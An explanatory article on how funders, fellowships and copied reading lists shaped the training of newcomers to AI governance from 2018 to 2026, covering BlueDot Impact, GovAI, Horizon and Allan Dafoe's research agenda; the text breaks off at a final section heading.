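# How fellowships, reading courses and shared syllabi taught a common set of AI governance questions

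## The courses and fellowships through which people enter AI governance

AI governance means the norms, laws, policies and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence, and the research on them. Researchers in the field write reports, policy memos and journal articles, mostly for officials and companies. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, is a think tank with offices in London and Washington. Its researchers study what role outside auditors should play in an AI company's decisions, how a proposed regulation would affect both the benefits and the risks of AI, and which forms of cooperation between the United States and China are viable. Much of this work concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. One branch, compute governance, studies how to steer AI development by monitoring or restricting the chips and data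 centres it needs.

Few universities have a department for AI governance. Since about 2018, many people have entered the field through free reading courses, discussion groups and paid fellowships. A few philanthropies pay for most of these programs. The largest early funder was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which gets its money mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

### Why the training grew up outside universities

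Newcomers in 2021 had no obvious place to start. BlueDot Impact, the nonprofit that now runs the largest courses, traces its origin to a few people at Cambridge who wanted to work on AI safety that year but found the main arguments scattered across the internet, and no courses or career paths. *AI Governance Course*, a post that launched a course in late 2021, similarly complained that nobody offered a broad, in-depth introduction to governance that large numbers of people could take.

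Both accounts come from people with a course to promote, but employers in Washington had a related problem. In 2019 Remco Zwetsloot, who later co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, was recruiting for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. As he described it in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), applicants who knew the technology well often had no policy experience, which made them risky to hire, and there were very few programmes to send them to. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation for donors, adds that fewer than 1% of AI PhD graduates go into government, where hiring is slow and pay is much lower.

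Open Philanthropy also spent on people because it often could not tell whether a given policy would help. Luke Muehlhauser's *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020) gives the example of tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, which might reduce the risk of catastrophe or might increase it by favouring AI development in countries with lower safety standards. Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, say that this uncertainty led the funder to spend on academic research, new institutions and training. Such spending is called field-building, and is meant to increase the number, skills and connections of people working on a subject. It suits a funder in doubt because a trained researcher is still useful after the favoured policy changes.

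### The ideas that the readings take for granted

Open Philanthropy was unsure about policies but much more confident about which problem mattered. Its reasons rest on three ideas that appear constantly in the field's reading lists, often without explanation.

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. It is small, with about 6,500 active members according to an estimate Muehlhauser used in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021). It is directly linked to the courses through BlueDot Impact, which began as a spin-off from a local group, Cambridge Effective Altruism.

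Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists give great weight to events that could end or permanently damage civilisation, because the outcome would affect everyone who might live afterwards. Open Philanthropy kept its AI grants in a longtermist portfolio, although Muehlhauser noted that most of the governance money had gone to people who, as far as the funder knew, were not longtermists.

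Transformative AI is Open Philanthropy's term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* (2019), Muehlhauser complained that most people who encounter the definition underestimate how large a change it describes. On six measures of human power and well-being, the change that followed the Industrial Revolution was far larger than the effect of the Black Death or the two world wars. In 2016, Open Philanthropy estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036.

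Together, these ideas imply that one part of AI governance matters most. Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy concentrates on work that may reduce catastrophic risks from transformative AI, whether or not the people doing it have such risks in mind. The courses are similarly limited in scope. BlueDot Impact's current governance course, *Frontier AI Governance*, covers the policies and institutions that affect increasingly capable AI, and BlueDot warns applicants that it does not cover corporate compliance.

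### Reading courses, research fellowships and policy placements

A reading course is a part-time course of set readings and small-group discussion, usually free and outside any university degree. Core readings are the ones every participant has to read. A facilitator, often a former participant, leads the discussion. BlueDot Impact now calls its facilitators "Teaching Fellows" and chooses people who work in the field. Its governance course has six units, each with four or five hours of reading and exercises followed by a two-hour online discussion. In 2023 the course took 12 weeks at about five hours a week, with the last four weeks for a project, but participants can now finish in six days.

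A research fellowship is a paid placement, typically of three months, in which a newcomer does a supervised research project. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, for example, is full-time and based in London. Fellows choose their own topic. They spend two weeks exploring the field, then settle on a proposal with advice from a supervisor, whom GovAI finds among its staff or wider network. They also attend weekly seminars and question sessions with experts. GovAI has no degree requirement, though it expects the most promising candidates to have done relevant graduate study, research or professional work.

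Policy placement fellowships train people and then pay for them to work in a government office or think tank. The best-known is the Horizon Fellowship in Washington. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces the call for the 2027 group. Fellows first train remotely and part-time for about three months, learning how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo. In April and May they approach possible hosts, and Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. Most start work in the summer. Horizon pays their salaries, and the hosts direct their work. Junior fellows, who typically have less than three years of full-time work experience and no PhD, can go only to think tanks. Other fellows can also apply to Congress or the executive branch. According to a job advertisement from the Horizon Institute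 for Public Service, the 2026 group was Horizon's largest yet.

| | Reading course | Research fellowship | Policy placement fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | BlueDot Impact, Frontier AI Governance | GovAI, UK Winter Fellowship 2027 | Horizon Fellowship 2027, from Binghamton University |
| Length | About 40 hours, over six days or six weeks | 18 January to 9 April, full-time | 6 months for junior fellows; 12 months for others, with a possible second term |
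| Pay | None; the course is free | £12,000, plus help with travel | Base salary of $78,000, $130,000 or at least $190,000, by level |
| Size | Discussion groups of about eight, per BlueDot Impact | More than 100 full-time fellows a year across all of GovAI's fellowships | 35 fellows in the 2026 group |
| Typical entrant | An engineer, lawyer or policy professional testing an interest | Someone with graduate study or work experience in a related area | A subject expert, often with no policy experience |

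Other research fellowships pay stipends broadly similar to GovAI's in London. Opportunities for Youth (2026), a listings site, reports a stipend of $21,000 for GovAI's fellowship in Washington. It reports $15,000 for the three-month fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, or $22,000 for senior fellows.

The categories overlap a little. GovAI also runs a 12-week evening programme that is effectively a reading course, with three hours of reading and two hours of sessions a week, but it is for people who already work in American government and think tanks.

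### Timeline, 2018 to 2026

- **2018.** GovAI, which Allan Dafoe had founded at Yale two years earlier, became an academic centre at the University of Oxford. It published its first research agenda the same year.
- **2021.** Students and others in Cambridge started reading groups on AI safety. GovAI left Oxford to become an independent nonprofit. Open Philanthropy recruited for a Technology Policy Fellowship of its own, and towards the end of the year the Cambridge organisers announced the first large governance course: eight weeks of reading and discussion, then a four-week project.
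- **2022.** The organisers founded BlueDot Impact in August, with a seed grant from a foundation. Jamie Bernardi, a co-founder, had meant to keep doing research on the side, but demand for the courses grew too quickly. Horizon, after a trial round inside Open Philanthropy, became a separate nonprofit. The earliest alumni accounts in ERA's *Alumni outcomes* also date from this year. ERA runs a research fellowship on AI safety and governance in Cambridge, which lasts ten weeks according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026).
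- **2023 and 2024.** BlueDot trained 900 people in the first of these years and 3,500 in the second, by the count in BlueDot Impact's *About us*, which covers its courses on AI safety and biosecurity as well as governance.
- **2025.** BlueDot began to run courses every month.
- **2026.** GovAI was running fellowships in Washington, in groups of about 20, alongside those in London. IAPS took 28 fellows and required all of them to spend the first two weeks in Washington. The Talos Network, which prepares people for AI policy careers in Europe, had joined the list of organisations where BlueDot's alumni work.

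The early centres of AI governance training were Oxford and Cambridge. Most of the later growth in policy training has been in Washington, where fellows can meet the officials who might use the research.

### Whether paying for training shapes the research

The funders of these programmes do not assign fellows research questions. GovAI's fellows choose their own, and Horizon's fellows agree on their work with their hosts. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon takes no policy positions and turns down donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes. Berger and Oehlsen say that Open Philanthropy gave its grantees considerable freedom and knowingly funded people who disagreed with one another about the risks and what to do. The Chronicle's interviewer nevertheless raised some AI experts' complaint that the funder's network pays too much attention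 to long-term risks and too little to harms already happening.

The complaint could be right even if all of those assurances are true. By the time fellows choose a topic, they have usually read something, talked to a supervisor and formed a view of which questions the field respects, all in settings that somebody paid for. A funder that never assigns a topic might therefore still shape what people study by paying for the training.

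If it can, the likeliest vehicle is the canonical question, a research question that newcomers learn to regard as central to the field. How to verify an international agreement on AI training is one. To get from a funder's priorities to a researcher's published work, such a question has to pass through several steps, and it could drop out at any of them:

1. **Funding.** A philanthropy decides which programmes to pay for.
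2. **Syllabus.** The people who design a course decide what every participant reads.
3. **Admission and project.** A programme picks its fellows, and each fellow settles on a project with a supervisor.
4. **Job.** The fellow finds a post, in the field or outside it.
5. **Later research.** Years on, the former fellow is still working on the question, or has moved to something else.

Alumni may work on the questions in a programme's syllabus because the programme admitted people who already cared about them. Finding the same questions in the syllabus and in the alumni's later work would therefore not be enough to show that the training had an effect. This kind of selection effect is possible here because many entrants are not new to the subject. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* range from undergraduates to a former senior official of the US Army, and at least six of the 28 had already been through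 another fellowship or seminar on AI safety or governance. One of the six, a computer science student, lists compute governance as a main interest and had done research at two other AI safety groups before IAPS. The student may have developed that interest at those groups or applied to them because of it.

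## How funders shape training by choosing programmes

In 2021 Open Philanthropy set up a fellowship in Washington, which it at first ran directly. The fellowship became Horizon and later caused a public dispute over its placements. Open Philanthropy sought applicants with an interest or expertise in the long-term effects of AI, biotechnology and related technologies on society, and asked each for up to 200 words on their motivation. Fellows who wanted to join a think tank or the executive branch then had eight weeks of readings, talks and group sessions. The funder had therefore selected these fellows for their interest in long-term effects and given them readings before a host could give them any work.

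Most of the money for training arrives indirectly, through organisations such as BlueDot Impact. The funder first states a goal. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, for example, states the goal of bringing new people into work on those risks and supporting the people already doing it. The funder then picks an organisation and often gives it a general support grant, which it can spend as it likes.

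After that, BlueDot makes the decisions that a student would notice. BlueDot Impact's *Case for support 2024-2026*, an appeal to donors, describes how BlueDot develops the course materials with subject experts and later introduces the best students to people in the field. BlueDot also shares data with GovAI, the AI company Anthropic and others so that they can look for recruits. Roughly 100 student groups run their own versions of the courses from old copies of the syllabus, so the readings also reach students who never enrol with BlueDot.

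### Why a funder unsure about policy paid for people

Muehlhauser opened the 2020 post on Open Philanthropy's governance grants by describing a study that two American foundations funded in 1991 on what might happen to the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons. The researchers briefed two senators, who introduced legislation later that year to help former Soviet states dismantle the weapons. Muehlhauser presented this as an example of how much the governance of technology can achieve, but did not recommend arms control for AI.

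The obstacle to doing the same for transformative AI was that the funder was unsure whether a given policy would help or harm. Muehlhauser called this "sign uncertainty" and had encountered it more often in AI governance than in some of the funder's other areas.

A footnote in the post shows what the uncertainty costs. Suppose a grant of $1 million has a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit. Its expected value is

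(0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 100) = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit.

A second grant also has a 40% chance of producing 100 units, but it has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm and a 40% chance of doing nothing. Its expected value is

(0.4 × 0) + (0.2 × −100) + (0.4 × 100) = 20 units, or $50,000 per unit.

The second grant is twice as likely to do great good as great harm, but each unit of benefit costs twice as much. A funder that accepts many failures in the hope of a few large successes can therefore tolerate grants that achieve nothing far more easily than grants that might do harm.

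Open Philanthropy responded by funding research into which goals were worth pursuing, work on the few goals it had come to favour, advice and training for governments and companies, and field-building. Training newcomers still leaves uncertainty about whether the effect will be good or bad, since a graduate may campaign for a harmful rule. It therefore matters who is trained, and Muehlhauser said the funder hoped to use field-building to find very capable people with a passion for making transformative AI turn out well.

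### What the funder spent

| Recipient | Date | Amount | What the money covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| People preparing for AI policy careers | 2020 | $593,540 | Scholarships |
| Technology Policy Fellowship | 2022 | $2,869,940 | 15 fellows, some of their hosts, and running costs |
| GovAI | 2020 to June 2025 | At least $15.8 million | Research and training, mostly without a split |
| BlueDot Impact | 2023 to 2025 | About $30.0 million | Courses on AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity |

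Only the grants in the first row were entirely for AI policy training. Open Philanthropy's *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers — Scholarship Support* says that Muehlhauser investigated those grants, which went to individuals who wanted to pursue or explore a career in AI policy. The 2022 fellowship cost about $191,000 per fellow, but it also covered biosecurity. Open Philanthropy lists fellows at the Center for Health Security as well as at the Brookings Institution and in a senator's office.

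The figure for GovAI combines $13.0 million from ten grants that Open Philanthropy lists up to February 2025 with $2.8 million from *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)*, a grant by Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Good Ventures also mentions a May 2025 grant without giving the amount, so the true total is higher. Two of the ten grants, together worth $3.0 million, have field-building in their titles, though Open Philanthropy described the larger one as funding research as well as a "talent pipeline".

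BlueDot came to rely on one funder more than it had planned. In 2024 it sought $5 million from perhaps six or more donors, hoping for one gift of over $2 million and several smaller ones. That August, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of about $4.98 million, almost the full amount, according to its *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)*. Good Ventures' notice of the same grant now lists $2,468,511, after a change in February 2025. Good Ventures lists the next grant as $25,649,888 over three years.

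The other two grants in the table's total are from 2023: $388,890 in Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2023)* and $1,542,364 in Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact — General Support (July 2023)*. The four grants, which exclude an earlier one from June 2022, equal about 86% of the $35 million that BlueDot Impact once reported having raised. BlueDot now reports a total of $71 million without naming the donors, so Open Philanthropy's share may have fallen. BlueDot has also awarded $12.6 million in grants to people changing careers or starting projects.

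The funder has also been looking for other donors. When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) turned its programme areas into funds that anyone with enough money can support. Outside donors had already given more than $300 million to causes it recommended, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that most of this went to global health.

Coefficient is still by far the largest funder of AI safety as a whole, of which training is only a part. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a list compiled in mid-2026 and based partly on guesswork, puts Coefficient's giving at $400 million in 2025, against $60 million for Longview Philanthropy, the next largest. Its estimates for 2026 are $1 billion for Coefficient, $350 million for Longview and $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation. If they are roughly right, organisers will have more funders to approach than they did in 2020.

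### An indirect choice of questions

Suppose one organiser wants to run a free course on how to verify an international agreement on AI training, and another wants to run a free course on how employers use AI to screen job applicants. A funder promises both organisers complete freedom over readings and speakers, but pays for only the first course. A year later, a few hundred more people know the literature on verification, though the funder never told anyone what to study.

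When funders choose programmes, they indirectly choose which questions are taught. This holds as long as programmes teach different things and a funder's goal affects which ones it picks.

Open Philanthropy's rules for applicants would probably have produced this result. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals*, which was open in 2024, offered money for training in six areas:

- technical AI governance, including compute governance;
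- policy development;
- the policies of frontier AI companies;
- international governance;
- law;
- strategic analysis of transformative AI.

The funder excluded governance work without major relevance to global catastrophic risks, so the course on job applicants would have had little chance of funding. Its examples of training it might support included GovAI's fellowships, Horizon, BlueDot's governance course, and the IAPS and Talos fellowships. These are most of the programmes a newcomer to the field is likely to hear about.

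Organisers could also infer the funder's priorities. Open Philanthropy told applicants that familiarity with the thinking behind its AI grants would probably improve their chances, and suggested readings such as *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* and *Frontier AI Regulation*. Its capacity-building programme named compute governance as a subject on which training might be neglected. Neither document set a syllabus, but an organiser designing a course to win this funding would have good reason to include those subjects and little reason to spend a week on hiring software.

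A funder's preference affects fellowships and courses differently. At $191,000 per fellow, Open Philanthropy could consider each person's motives. BlueDot expected its costs to fall to £550 (about $700) per student in 2024. A funder cannot know the students at that price, so it is in effect paying for a reading list and the judgment of whoever compiles it.

### The evidence against a fixed agenda

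Muehlhauser's post contains evidence that the funder was not pushing a programme of its own. In 2020 it had no concrete list of intermediate goals to support because its views on them were still changing. Grantees did not have to share its motive, and its early governance grants went to established institutions such as the Wilson Center, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the World Economic Forum.

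The first point is weaker now, because by 2024 the funder had its six areas and, within them, ideas as specific as "if-then commitments", in which a company promises certain precautions if its models reach a given level of capability. But choosing an area of study is different from choosing a policy goal. In its 2024 call, the funder welcomed research arguing that a proposed policy would be unfeasible or unwise, so a researcher with a grant to study compute governance could conclude that restricting chips is a mistake. It is much easier to show that the funder influences which questions people ask than that it influences their answers.

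The second point applies better to research and to training for serving officials than to training for newcomers. Open Philanthropy did not mind why the Wilson Center was interested in AI. But it wanted new people to share its concern about AI, and it asked applicants about their motives in the 2021 fellowship call. Even so, in the later call it expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff.

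GovAI's output is also evidence against a narrow agenda. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes research on how much of companies' work AI could affect, how the US Department of Labor could measure AI's effect on jobs, and whether data centres are cheaper to build in the United Arab Emirates than in the United States. In the same year, GovAI received several million dollars from Open Philanthropy and hosted a record 74 full-time fellows. However, staff and their collaborators carried out most of these projects, so they show little about what the fellows chose to work on.

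Coefficient has since broadened its interests beyond catastrophe. According to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), it offered $10–30 million in 2026 for work on AI and human health and wellbeing, especially in low- and middle-income countries, and the money can pay for field-building. If the grants produce a new group of researchers who specialise in AI and health in those countries, this will be another case of a funder changing what people study by choosing what to pay for.

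A more serious difficulty is that Open Philanthropy may have picked the Cambridge organisers because they already taught what it cared about. They ran their reading groups before BlueDot existed, so the grants to BlueDot cannot have created their interest in the subject. This would be a selection effect among organisations, similar to the one among students. The grants would then have greatly increased the number of people BlueDot could teach, with little influence on what it taught them.

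A funder can limit the effect of its own taste by varying who chooses. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund divided the twelve evaluators for its 2025 round, which advised the donor Jaan Tallinn on grants, into a main track, a "Fairness" track and a "Freedom" track. A course that did not appeal to one group might still interest another.

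### Whether the training would have existed anyway

A defender of the funding can reply that there would have been less training of any kind without it. Few other donors were available. In its 2024 call, Open Philanthropy estimated that all philanthropy aimed at catastrophic risks from AI totalled less than $200 million a year, compared with about $10 billion that donors gave to reduce climate risk in 2022. It warned that some proposals it liked would go unfunded.

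The funder also tried to avoid paying for what others would have funded. According to Open Philanthropy's *Career development and transition funding* (2022), its scheme for individuals was less likely to support anyone who could get equivalent money elsewhere. In the present version of the scheme, described in Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*, the funder is still especially interested in people who want to work on risks from AI or on biological catastrophes.

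The reply is most convincing for the reading courses, which had no obvious rival when they began. It is less convincing for Washington, where the 2021 call listed three comparable fellowships, run by TechCongress, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) and the Scoville programme. But those programmes were not meeting demand. TechCongress received seven placement offers for each of its fellows in 2020, and 100 congressional offices were interested in the AAAS's 30 congressional fellows in 2019. Open Philanthropy's fellows therefore probably added to the number of technical people in policy jobs rather than just taking places from others.

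This is consistent with the argument about questions, because the same grant can enlarge a field and favour some questions over others. To show that the funding did harm, a critic would also have to show either that it displaced broader training or that the same donors would otherwise have paid for something broader. The grant records offer little support for the first claim. As for the second, Moskovitz and Tuna could have funded something broader, but it is hard to know whether they would have.

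Coefficient Giving closed its open call for governance proposals in January 2026, so organisers now have one less way to propose a subject that the funder has overlooked. *Request for Proposals* says that the funder expects to give more to AI governance in 2026 and that its staff will spend more of their time finding the important gaps themselves.

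## How a research agenda became a shared syllabus

Before the first large governance course began in January 2022, newcomers learned the subject from reading lists that researchers and student groups wrote and shared. Several of these lists recommended a 2018 research agenda and a 2020 essay, both by Allan Dafoe, the founder of GovAI.

### The 2018 agenda

In *AI Governance* (2018), Dafoe tried to map a field that hardly existed for researchers who might work in it. The agenda is more than 50 pages long and consists largely of questions. Dafoe thought these questions were urgent partly because the median AI expert in one survey gave AI about a 10% chance of outdoing people at every task within a decade, and about a 25% chance within two. Dafoe feared four kinds of catastrophe: totalitarian rule that nobody could overthrow, war between great powers, superhuman AI that does not share human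 values, and a slow loss of things people value but must give up to compete with rivals. Each would harm people in other countries and later generations, so those who cause the harm have too little reason to prevent it.

The agenda has three clusters of questions:

| Cluster | Topics | An example of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Technical landscape | What advanced AI could do, how soon it might arrive, how hard it is to make safe | Can outsiders tell whether an AI system is safe? |
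| AI politics | Domestic politics, the international economy, international security | When would a state take control of AI research or make it secret? |
| AI ideal governance | Shared values, institutions, visions of a good outcome | What would countries build if they could cooperate? |

Dafoe compared the agenda's three parts to planning a new city. The technical landscape corresponds to the price and strength of steel, politics to the conflicts among developers, residents and businesses, and ideal governance to the master plan. Before the agenda appeared, CISAC, a Stanford security centre, had used nearly the same three parts in *Governing the AI Revolution*, its notice for a talk that Dafoe prepared while still at Yale.

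Answers in one cluster affect the others. Dafoe argued that if preventing a catastrophe adds only 1–10% to the cost of developing a system, the world can probably manage without radical new institutions. If it adds 10–100%, much depends on whether companies have good incentives. If it adds more than 100%, governments may need to take extreme measures.

Dafoe thought international security was potentially the most important topic. A developer racing to build advanced AI gains a great deal from being ahead, which is a reason to be less cautious. Dafoe asked whether a race becomes more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks, and how countries could avoid or end one. Countries are more likely to reach an agreement if each can quickly check that the others are complying. Such checks looked harder for AI than for other technologies, though Dafoe hoped technical research would help.

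The agenda also sketches four international bodies of increasing strength. The weakest would only set safety standards. The second, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, would also check compliance and authorise states to punish violations. The third could enforce the rules itself, and the fourth would develop advanced AI and hold a monopoly on it. A newcomer who studies how to verify an international agreement on AI training is therefore working on a question Dafoe posed in 2018.

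### What Dafoe set aside

Dafoe explained in the preface that the agenda concentrates on extreme risks because its intended readers, including many effective altruists, prioritize extreme stakes. Dafoe did not claim that these risks were likely or necessarily the most important. The agenda also covers inequality, unemployment and surveillance, but Dafoe considered domestic politics generally less relevant if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, was less than ten years away. Ideal governance was the least developed cluster, both in the agenda and in researchers' work.

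There were other starting points. That spring, Ito and Zittrain's (2018) MIT course, *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, had covered subjects such as algorithmic decision-making and individual rights.

Open Philanthropy, which later funded the courses, was among the GovAI funders Dafoe thanked in *GovAI Annual Report 2018*. The agenda also gives special thanks to Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy for their comments and related work. These connections make it hard to tell whether the funder's priorities shaped the agenda or the agenda shaped the funder's priorities. Dafoe did depart from Open Philanthropy's definition of "transformative AI", which used the Industrial Revolution as a comparison. He deliberately set a lower threshold so that the field could learn from people who studied less dramatic changes.

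Dafoe also did not intend the agenda as a canon. The preface describes it as one possible introduction and warns that some topics were beyond Dafoe's expertise. Dafoe advised researchers to look for questions that were important, tractable and neglected, and suggested, as a simple rule, starting with the ones that interested them most.

### The 2020 essay

Dafoe (2020), in an essay also called *AI Governance*, argued for a broader field than many longtermists wanted. They often imagined a single AI system far more intelligent than people. Dafoe described two other possibilities. One is a varied "ecology" of AI systems, some more like services or companies than agents. The other is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, which could change wars, wages and governments even if no system ever becomes superintelligent.

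The broader view makes it easier to see what Dafoe called structural risks. The combustion engine led to urban sprawl and climate change, but it is hard to blame any one person or company for either. Someone who looks only for misuse and accidents will miss such harms. Dafoe therefore wanted AI governance to be a "Metropolis" with close links to computer science, social science and policymaking, instead of an "Island".

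The second half of the essay is about what research is for. Dafoe described a "product model" in which a funder pays for written answers to specific questions. But he estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research came from other things, including expertise, contacts, prestige, and the screening, training and placing of junior researchers.

Dafoe's example was the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee the need for global control. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on details of diplomacy, technology and personality that nobody could have planned for. Dafoe expected any detailed plan for controlling AI, written years in advance, to fail as well, but he thought the people who had worked on it would still be better prepared.

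The 80% is a personal estimate by the head of a research centre that needed money for junior staff. The nuclear example shows only that experts are useful and doesn't support any particular figure. Dafoe also accepted that aiming for good research might still be the best way to get the other benefits. But someone who agrees with the essay has a strong reason to pay for courses and fellowships, since new researchers are then the main product of the research. That same year Muehlhauser, who also commented on this essay, gave a different reason for training people: Open Philanthropy was unsure which policies would help.

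### Reading lists before the course

GovAI listed an AI governance syllabus among its 2020 publications. Newcomers could also use the *Reading Guide for the Global Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) by Maas, Flynn and Fischer, from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that then housed GovAI.

The student group EA Oxford showed that an organiser new to the subject could run a reading group with little more than a syllabus. The syllabus, by Markus Anderljung of GovAI, covered nine topics with two or three readings each. Participants read for about two hours a week, commented in a shared document and then talked online for an hour. About ten people attended at least once, and five, including the organiser, came nearly every week.

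The group invited members who had already taken its in-depth fellowship on effective altruism, so most of them probably knew and accepted many of the ideas behind the readings. They were still happy to criticise what they read. One participant decided against a career in AI governance as a result, which the organiser counted as a success.

An unsigned list from about 2021 shows how these lists grew out of one another. Its compiler combined four older sources: two people's recommendations, the readings of an earlier Oxford group, and one week of a syllabus on social science and existential risk. The core readings for the first topic are Dafoe's 2020 essay and pages 5 to 13 of the 2018 agenda, which contain the introduction and the overview of the three clusters. A newcomer who read only the assigned pages would have missed the preface on pages 2 and 3, where Dafoe explains that the agenda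 focused on extreme risks to suit a particular audience.

The next four topics are forecasting, China, near-term and long-term concerns, and American public opinion. The compiler described the rest as "in flux". Ideal governance has no topic of its own. The compiler included opposing views. One forecasting text reports that the computing power behind leading AI models doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018, and gives this as a reason to expect rapid progress. In the next text, Ben Garfinkel draws the opposite conclusion from the same trend. The readings on China include testimony by Jeffrey Ding that China was not about to overtake the United States in AI.

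The topics were wide-ranging, but a newcomer would have learned about them mostly from one group of colleagues. Dafoe wrote or co-wrote four of the 11 core readings in these five topics, and other people at GovAI or the Future of Humanity Institute wrote or co-wrote at least four more. Few researchers were working on these questions at the time, so a careful compiler might have chosen many of the same authors.

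The careers organisation 80,000 Hours handled this better in Bowerman's *AI policy and security/safety introductory reading list*. Bowerman gave Dafoe's essay three stars, the highest priority, and the agenda one star, but stated in the first lines that the list takes a security and safety perspective, and linked there to lists from other perspectives, including one from Harvard.

### The course of late 2021

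By 2021 more than a dozen reading lists were in circulation, but a list does not provide a discussion group or a reason to finish the reading on time. *AI Governance Course*, an online course on the governance of transformative AI, was meant to provide both, along with context and information about careers. It took two to four hours a week and included readings, discussion and talks by outside speakers.

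The format was close to that of a course on technical AI safety. In *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* (2021), Ngo describes groups of four to six people who met with a facilitator for an hour and a half each week to discuss the readings and exercises. Facilitators received $1,000. The safety course's organisers first planned only a governance track, which would have replaced three of the course's eight weeks. A full governance curriculum appeared on 29 November 2021, and the first participants took it from January to March 2022.

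The organiser later deleted the original reading list from the announcement because most of it was out of date. The copy of the announcement on the forum LessWrong, *AI Governance Fundamentals*, no longer has the list either, so it is unclear how closely the first version followed the earlier lists. The course did use Dafoe's agenda at some point. A podcast of the course readings has Dafoe's "International Security" and "AI Ideal Governance" sections under week 4, so participants were reading the cluster that Dafoe had called the least developed. The agenda is also still in *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* (2023), a participant's copy of a later list.

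### What other groups kept and changed

The *AI Governance High Energy Reading Group* in Toronto used the readings from the published curriculum but dropped the homework, so that people could read each short text at the meeting and then discuss it. Attendees could also take on a role, such as presenter, summariser or silent participant.

Students at Harvard changed the readings. In *Governance Course*, a participant in their version describes a first week with a video on neural networks, a report on computing power, data and algorithms as things policymakers can control, and two articles on whether AI progress will continue. That week included neither of Dafoe's texts.

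MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), a student group, made larger changes. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) keeps the name and eight-week length of the technical safety course, but participants do all the work at the meetings. Governance takes up one week, *Week 7*, with core readings on legal liability for harm caused by AI, compute governance, American export controls and a survey of regulatory tools.

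MAIA has dropped Dafoe's two texts from this week as well, though some of the agenda's questions remain. The recommended readings include a report on verifying international agreements on AI and a paper on international institutions. Liability, which has no heading in the agenda, is now half of the session's title.

AI Safety USC, a student group in Los Angeles, combined technical safety and governance in a single curriculum of mostly short readings and credited the earlier curricula that had influenced it. AIGS, in Canada, instead recommends that people take BlueDot Impact's governance course first, then adds its own material on middle powers, Canada's AI industry and the people who make Canadian policy.

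### Why organisers copy, and what goes wrong

Copying a syllabus saves volunteers a lot of work. An organiser who is new to a field cannot easily tell which 20 papers matter, and there was no standard textbook to consult in 2021. The Oxford organiser attributed much of the group's success to a syllabus from someone who understood the field well. By October 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism was directing local groups to the ready-made safety and governance curricula, including a version of the safety curriculum for groups that wanted to do all the reading in a two-hour session.

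The same lack of time makes copies go out of date. AIGS last updated its course in October 2025 and is looking for a volunteer to take it over. The unsigned list from 2021 now has a warning at the top that it is "pretty old and in my opinion not that good", with a link to a newer one. *Governance Course*, a participant's account, describes the Harvard group's first week as a little dated, even though one of its articles was from 2024, because several important AI models had come out since. A commenter replied that compute governance might soon be unable to prevent the creation of dangerous AI, because better algorithms would reduce the computing power needed. A group that copies a syllabus without following such arguments may keep teaching a policy after its main assumption has failed.

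Local editing keeps a course current but makes its name less informative about what it covers. Between the spring and summer of 2026, MAIA renamed the unit "Transformative AI and Current Trajectory" to "Trends & Timelines" without changing its description. That change is harmless, but MAIA's course spends one week on governance, while the similarly named course of 2022 spent eight.

### A common vocabulary and one early choice

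Groups that keep the same core avoid repeating basic work. AIGS can start with Canada because its participants already know what compute governance is. A former participant can lead a discussion without preparing a course from scratch, and people from Toronto and Oxford can argue about verification without first defining it.

The drawback is that repeated recommendations begin to look like independent judgments. A newcomer who sees five lists open with the same essay may conclude that five experts chose it, even if four of the compilers copied the fifth. The unsigned list shows that compilers did borrow in this way, so the number of lists that include a text is weak evidence of its quality.

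Copying does not seem to have fixed the texts permanently, since Harvard and MIT students soon replaced Dafoe's. The questions have lasted longer, though this may be because they are still important and unanswered rather than because they were copied. For example, countries that want an agreement on AI still need a way to check compliance.

A syllabus also has limited control over what people take from it. The report read in the first week at Harvard discussed removing bias from the data used to train AI systems, including those that help decide on parole. *Governance Course*, written by a participant, dismissed this as mostly irrelevant to current governance work because there were bigger problems. The participant had already taken a course on AI alignment and wanted to slow AI development, and probably arrived with those priorities.

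## What the largest governance course taught, 2022 to 2026

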